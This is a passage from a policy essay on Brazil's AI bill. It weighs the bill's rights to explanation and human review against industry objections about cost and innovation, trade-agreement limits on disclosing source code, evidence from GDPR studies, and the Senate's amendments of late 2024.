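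It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is outside the postponed part of the Act, so going by its wording, people can already ask for explanations. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a company could argue that the right has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

### Trade agreements and source code

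Rielli was concerned that trade agreements could make these rights ineffective by banning the disclosure of source code, the instructions that programmers write. In the Digital Watch transcript, she says the definitions are so broad that they may also cover algorithms and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. An authority might then be unable to read a system's code or even test the system from outside.

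She conceded that accountability often does not require disclosing code. Members of the public, experts and regulators need different information. The rejected applicant needs to know that the gap in her employment mattered, which she would not learn from thousands of lines of code. The ruling in C-203/22 supports the concession, since the court did not accept a complex formula as an adequate explanation.

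A ban on disclosure therefore threatens audits more than individual explanations. But the two are connected, because an applicant may need a regulator to examine the program to find out that an employer's explanation was false.

Trade agreements usually contain exceptions for this purpose. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, lets regulators and courts demand source code for a specific investigation. That could help someone who has already complained, but not an authority that wants to check every hiring program before employers use it. Rielli said experience had shown that such exceptions were insufficient, but she gave no example.

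The danger was also less immediate than her warning suggests. She acknowledged that Brazil had not joined any of the large regional agreements with these bans. She worried about the e-commerce negotiations at the World Trade Organization, where Brazil had become more active, and about the lack of contact between its trade negotiators and the officials working on AI. A month after the panel, the United States withdrew its support for source-code bans in those negotiations, and the text the negotiators published in July 2024 contains no such ban. For now, the bill's own protection of trade secrets is a more likely obstacle to an explanation.

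### Proposals in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber has not changed the chapter on rights, so the Senate's wording is still the starting point.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede has asked the deputies to extend the three high-risk rights to any system that demonstrably causes harm or danger. It accepts that rights should vary with risk, so its proposal is a compromise between the 2023 bill and the Senate text. The shopper could claim these rights if she could demonstrate harm, but that would be difficult without the explanation she was asking for. The coalition also proposes a right to human review that would apply to every system, subject to the context and the state of the art. This would help the shopper more, because she would not have to prove harm.

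In September 2025, when Rielli was one of its three directors, Data Privacy Brasil proposed adding a right to object to the use of personal data for training AI to Article 5. The organisation argued that X, LinkedIn and Meta had started to use their customers' data for training by default, and that the existing right to object under the LGPD had not worked well. The proposal would widen the baseline of rights, but it would not restore explanation, contestation or human review to it.

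The separate consumer bill that a committee approved in June 2026 would do more for consumers. According to TeleSíntese, companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI and explain the purpose of their algorithms in accessible language. Consumers could ask for the criteria behind an automated decision, within the limits of trade secrecy, and could then appeal the decision and have a person review it. They could also have their personal data, except credit information, deleted from databases used to train or operate AI.

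TeleSíntese does not report any requirement that the system be high-risk. The bill would therefore bring consumers closer to Rielli's baseline than the Senate text does, if a personalised price counts as an automated decision. The job applicant is not the employer's customer, so she would still depend on the general AI bill.

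## The objection that rights duties hinder innovation

Most of the bill's business critics object to its cost, not to AI law as such. A company that owes explanations and human reviews to the people its software affects must pay for staff, records and legal advice. If the cost is too high, the company may never launch the product, which deprives people of a useful service and benefits large competitors.

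The most detailed version of this objection comes from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and more than 85 companies. In January 2024, CIPL praised the original bill's risk-based approach but wanted to limit explanations to higher-risk uses. The Senate has since accepted much of this criticism. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), in its *Agenda Legislativa da Indústria 2026* (2026), welcomes the Senate text for no longer applying a broad set of rights indiscriminately to every system.

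The main replies to the critics are in the joint 2024 analysis by Zanatta and Rielli.

### Small firms

Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If setting up a procedure for answering requests costs R$200,000, that is R$0.20 per customer for a company with a million customers, but R$200 for a startup with a thousand. CIPL also warned that smaller companies and open-source developers would suffer if the law treated everyone involved in making and using a system alike.

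Zanatta and Rielli reply that risk regulation can favour small businesses and innovative ventures. The Senate text does not cover research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as long as companies obey consumer, environmental and data protection law. It also provides for sandboxes, supervised trials in which a company tests a system for a limited period under relaxed rules. Small companies, startups and research institutions get priority access to them.

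In 2025, Marina Pita, a director in the digital policy secretariat of Brazil's presidency, told the Chamber's AI committee about a further concession. According to her *PL 2338/2023 Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, the authority must consider a company's size and the system's complexity when deciding how quickly and by what procedure the company must explain a result.

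These measures do little to reduce the cost of complying with baseline rights. The research exemption ends when the product goes on sale, which is when most people first encounter it. A sandbox is also temporary and helps only the companies that get in. CIPL was concerned that participants would remain liable for harm during the trial. The concession on explanations applies only to high-risk systems. A three-person company selling a low-risk chatbot therefore gets no relief from the duties it owes to everyone.

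A better reply is that most of those duties add little cost. The company can display a standard icon to show that its chatbot is automated, and it already has to comply with the LGPD. The non-discrimination duty could cost more, because a company has to compare results between groups to find indirect discrimination. CIPL pointed out that this often requires sensitive data, such as people's race. A small shop that rents its software may have neither the data nor enough access to the program. It would need help from the developer, which a sandbox for new products does not provide.

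### Requests and lawsuits

CIPL also worried about the number of requests. The original bill did not define who counts as "affected" by a system, and CIPL thought the term could cover almost everyone, even people with no connection to Brazil. If people could contest the results of low-risk systems, companies might be unable to keep up. FIEMG, the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, makes a similar point in *Privacidade em Pauta*, its study of the Senate text. It argues that human review of every automated decision could cost so much that lawmakers are justified in reserving the right to review for systems with a greater impact.

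For high-risk systems, the burden may be manageable. If 50,000 people apply to a large employer and 2% of them ask for a review that takes a recruiter 15 minutes, the reviews take 250 hours in total. Reading every application for three minutes would have taken 2,500 hours, so the employer keeps nine-tenths of the time its program saved. An app that makes millions of trivial recommendations a day could not review even a small share of them by hand, and the Senate text does not require it to. But FIEMG acknowledges that a system outside the high-risk tier can still affect someone significantly, and that person loses the right to a review.

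Lawsuits are harder to limit, because nobody yet knows what the courts will consider "abusive" discrimination. Article 37 also lets a judge make the company disprove a claim if the victim is in a weak position or the system makes the claim too difficult to prove. Guidance from regulators could reduce the uncertainty, but it would not bind the courts on every point.

Rielli values the baseline partly because it lets people sue, so she could not consistently promise that it would lead to few lawsuits. A defender of her position has to argue that the lawsuits are worth their cost.

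Pita gives European examples. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024. The company had used algorithms to exclude couriers without explaining the decisions or allowing a review. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ruled in favour of Uber and Ola drivers who had not received information about automated decisions on their rides, fees and exclusion from the platforms. These complaints were not trivial, because the workers' incomes were at stake. But Pita chose the cases to support regulation, and they do not show how many weak claims companies had to answer.

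### Models that nobody can fully explain

According to CIPL, a company may be technically unable to describe a system's logic, so the duty should apply only "where possible and appropriate". Large neural networks are the hardest case because their results depend on billions of numbers, hardly any of which would mean anything to a rejected job applicant.

However, a company can often explain a result without understanding every step inside the model. For example, an employer can take a rejected application that shows a two-year gap in employment, remove the gap, and run it again. If the program now accepts the applicant, the gap affected the decision. The method is imperfect because two factors can combine so that removing either one alone changes nothing. Some generative models also give different answers to the same input, so the employer would have to repeat the test many times. But CIPL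 itself accepts that companies should find simple ways to tell people the reasons or criteria behind a decision, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

Zanatta and Rielli point out that the Senate text makes allowances for trade secrets and the state of the art, which partly answers the objection. They do not discuss how far these allowances could weaken the rights.

The state-of-the-art clause could reward companies for choosing opaque software. Suppose one employer scores applicants on ten listed factors and another uses a neural network. The second employer might claim that it can explain less and therefore owes its applicants less, even though it chose the program. Regulators could prevent this by asking what explanation is achievable for hiring in general, rather than for the particular model. The text gives them a basis for this because it always requires companies to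 take effective and proportionate measures.

Letting companies withhold trade secrets from explanations protects investment in new models, but the factor a company most wants to hide may be the one that decided the case. The applicant cannot judge whether the secrecy is justified, so without independent checks she could receive an explanation that is useless to her.

### Principles and sector rules

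Other critics doubt that Brazil needs detailed AI rules. CIPL wants the law to build on existing legislation and define the outcomes companies must achieve, but let them choose the methods. In FIEMG's chapter on liability, Bernardo Grossi argues that special rules on compensation may be unnecessary. Brazil's Consumer Code already makes suppliers liable for defective products and services without proof of fault, and the Civil Code does the same for inherently risky activities. A parallel system for AI could produce conflicting interpretations.

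This argument is convincing for compensation but weaker for information. Someone who does not know that a program rejected her cannot easily use even a generous liability rule. The LGPD helps with fully automated decisions, but not when a recruiter approves the program's recommendation.

On sector rules, Zanatta and Rielli reply that the Senate text already relies on existing regulators, while the ANPD would regulate activities that no other agency covers. This matters for hiring, which happens in every sector. If each regulator wrote its own rules without a general law, a person applying to a bank could have different rights from one applying to a bakery.

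But when many agencies enforce a general law, a bank might have to deal with both the ANPD and the central bank over the same program. CNI wants the deputies to prohibit overlapping penalties and to let companies correct a breach after receiving notice. The first change would reduce duplication without taking any right away from the applicant. The second could weaken enforcement if companies had no reason to comply until someone complained.

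### What studies of the GDPR measured

The best evidence for the critics comes from Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that the law reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run. That estimate does not include the value of better privacy.

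Investment suffered too. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that European technology ventures had fewer funding rounds and raised less money than American ones after the law took effect. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) compared companies with more and less exposure to the European market. Profits at exposed companies fell by 8% and sales by 2%. Large technology companies were mostly unaffected, while profits at small ones fell by almost twice the average, which supports the claim about small firms.

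Pita answered the innovation objection by citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology to the lack of a single digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a failure to attract foreign talent. These problems could plausibly explain Europe's long-standing gap with the United States, but they do not explain why the number of new apps fell so sharply in 2018, since Europe had the same problems in 2017. Pita also noted that healthcare is heavily regulated and highly innovative, but the sector might be innovative despite its regulation.

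Brazil cannot use the GDPR studies to estimate what a right to an explanation would cost. The European law introduced or strengthened rules on consent, security, record-keeping and contracts at the same time, along with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. An app developer might have left because of the fines or the consent rules without receiving a single request for an explanation. To isolate the cost of one right, researchers would need to compare companies that differed only in whether they had to honor it.

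Brazilian companies already have to follow a data protection law, the LGPD, so much of the cost that the European studies measured would not be a new cost of Brazil's AI bill. But human review of high-risk decisions could be more expensive than the average duty under the GDPR. CNI gives no figure for the cost of the rights in its case for changing the bill, and FIEMG says only that reviewing every decision could be expensive. A useful estimate would start with how many people request reviews under the LGPD and how long companies take to answer those requests.

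### What the Senate cut in late 2024

At the Geneva panel in 2023, Rielli predicted opposition to the provisions that would constrain large technology companies. Brasil de Fato reported just before the committee's vote that Google, Meta and CNI were resisting the bill. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who supported stronger regulation, wrote in an opinion article for Brasil de Fato that companies were using the innovation argument to press senators and the government for fewer obligations. They also thought the government had begun to favour a weaker text after its economic ministries joined the talks.

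On 28 November 2024 Gomes, the rapporteur, removed most of the rules specific to workers, including those on mass layoffs. According to Zanatta and Rielli, he was responding to requests from CNI. Valente and Martins say he also removed a guarantee of human review for automated decisions affecting workers. Workers kept some of that protection, because the general right to human review covers high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, promotion and dismissal. Gomes also made more projects eligible for simplified rules, such as projects that serve industrial policy or encourage innovation in production.

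The December changes affected technology companies more directly. Gomes removed information integrity from the criteria for new high-risk uses, citing freedom of expression. He also added an article that leaves rules on online content, including AI used to moderate or recommend it, to separate legislation. Finally, he deleted a requirement that developers of generative AI identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and access to information before selling their systems. Pita dates this deletion to the full Senate's vote, but Zanatta and Rielli reported it before that vote.

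Senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting the remaining worker protections, which he called "excessive bureaucracy" that could hinder adoption, and the copyright rules, which he considered too complex to settle in this bill. Gomes rejected both amendments. The text kept the risk tiers, the algorithmic impact assessment and the authorities' power to add high-risk uses. The chapter on rights did not change in this last round.

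Rielli's forecast was therefore partly right. The deleted duty on generative AI fits it well, but the cuts to worker protections followed pressure from employers across industry, not only from large technology companies. The lobbying in those final weeks also weakened risk-based duties more than baseline rights, which the Senate had already narrowed. By the time the committee voted, Gomes could name the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP among the supporters of his report.

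### Industry and government since 2025

The innovation argument remained prominent in the Chamber. Its AI committee held twelve public meetings between May and September 2025, the first to agree a work plan. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) reports that companies and business groups supplied 33.1% of the outside speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 15%. The study comes from Data Privacy Brasil but expressly does not represent the organisation's position.

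How speakers were divided among the sessions matters more than the totals. Business representatives made up two-thirds of the speakers on national competitiveness and half of those at the first session on infrastructure and sandboxes. Civil society had no speakers at either session or at the second session on sandboxes. Business and civil society had equal numbers of speakers at the session on fundamental rights. Deputies therefore heard about the costs of regulation mostly without input from groups that represent the people it is meant to protect. Rodrigues and colleagues nevertheless concluded that clear rules and innovation reinforce each other, because predictable law encourages investment.

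Business opinion in 2026 is mixed. In May, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) carried a warning that the Senate text could undermine the predictability it was meant to provide. In July, Startupi described the delay to the bill as a regulatory vacuum for companies. A company may dislike the proposed rules and still find it hard to plan without any.

CNI's remaining demands mostly concern other parts of the bill. It wants changes to the impact assessment requirement, objective criteria for adding or removing high-risk uses, and a different system of copyright payments. None of the changes it lists would remove the rights to information, explanation or human review. CNI, the largest industry lobby, seems to find the Senate's compromise on individual rights tolerable.

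The government also defends the compromise. Pita praised the Senate text for protecting rights according to risk while giving small companies more flexibility. The executive has since sent Congress a complementary bill to create the system of regulators that would enforce the law.

Copyright has become a more prominent dispute about cost. Government representatives and specialists at a debate in August 2026 wanted the law to protect journalism and authors without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reported in November that the bill would still make AI developers pay the owners of protected works. Those payments could be a large expense for a company that trains models, but they are separate from the baseline rights Rielli wants for people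 affected by AI systems, so deputies could change the payments without changing those rights.
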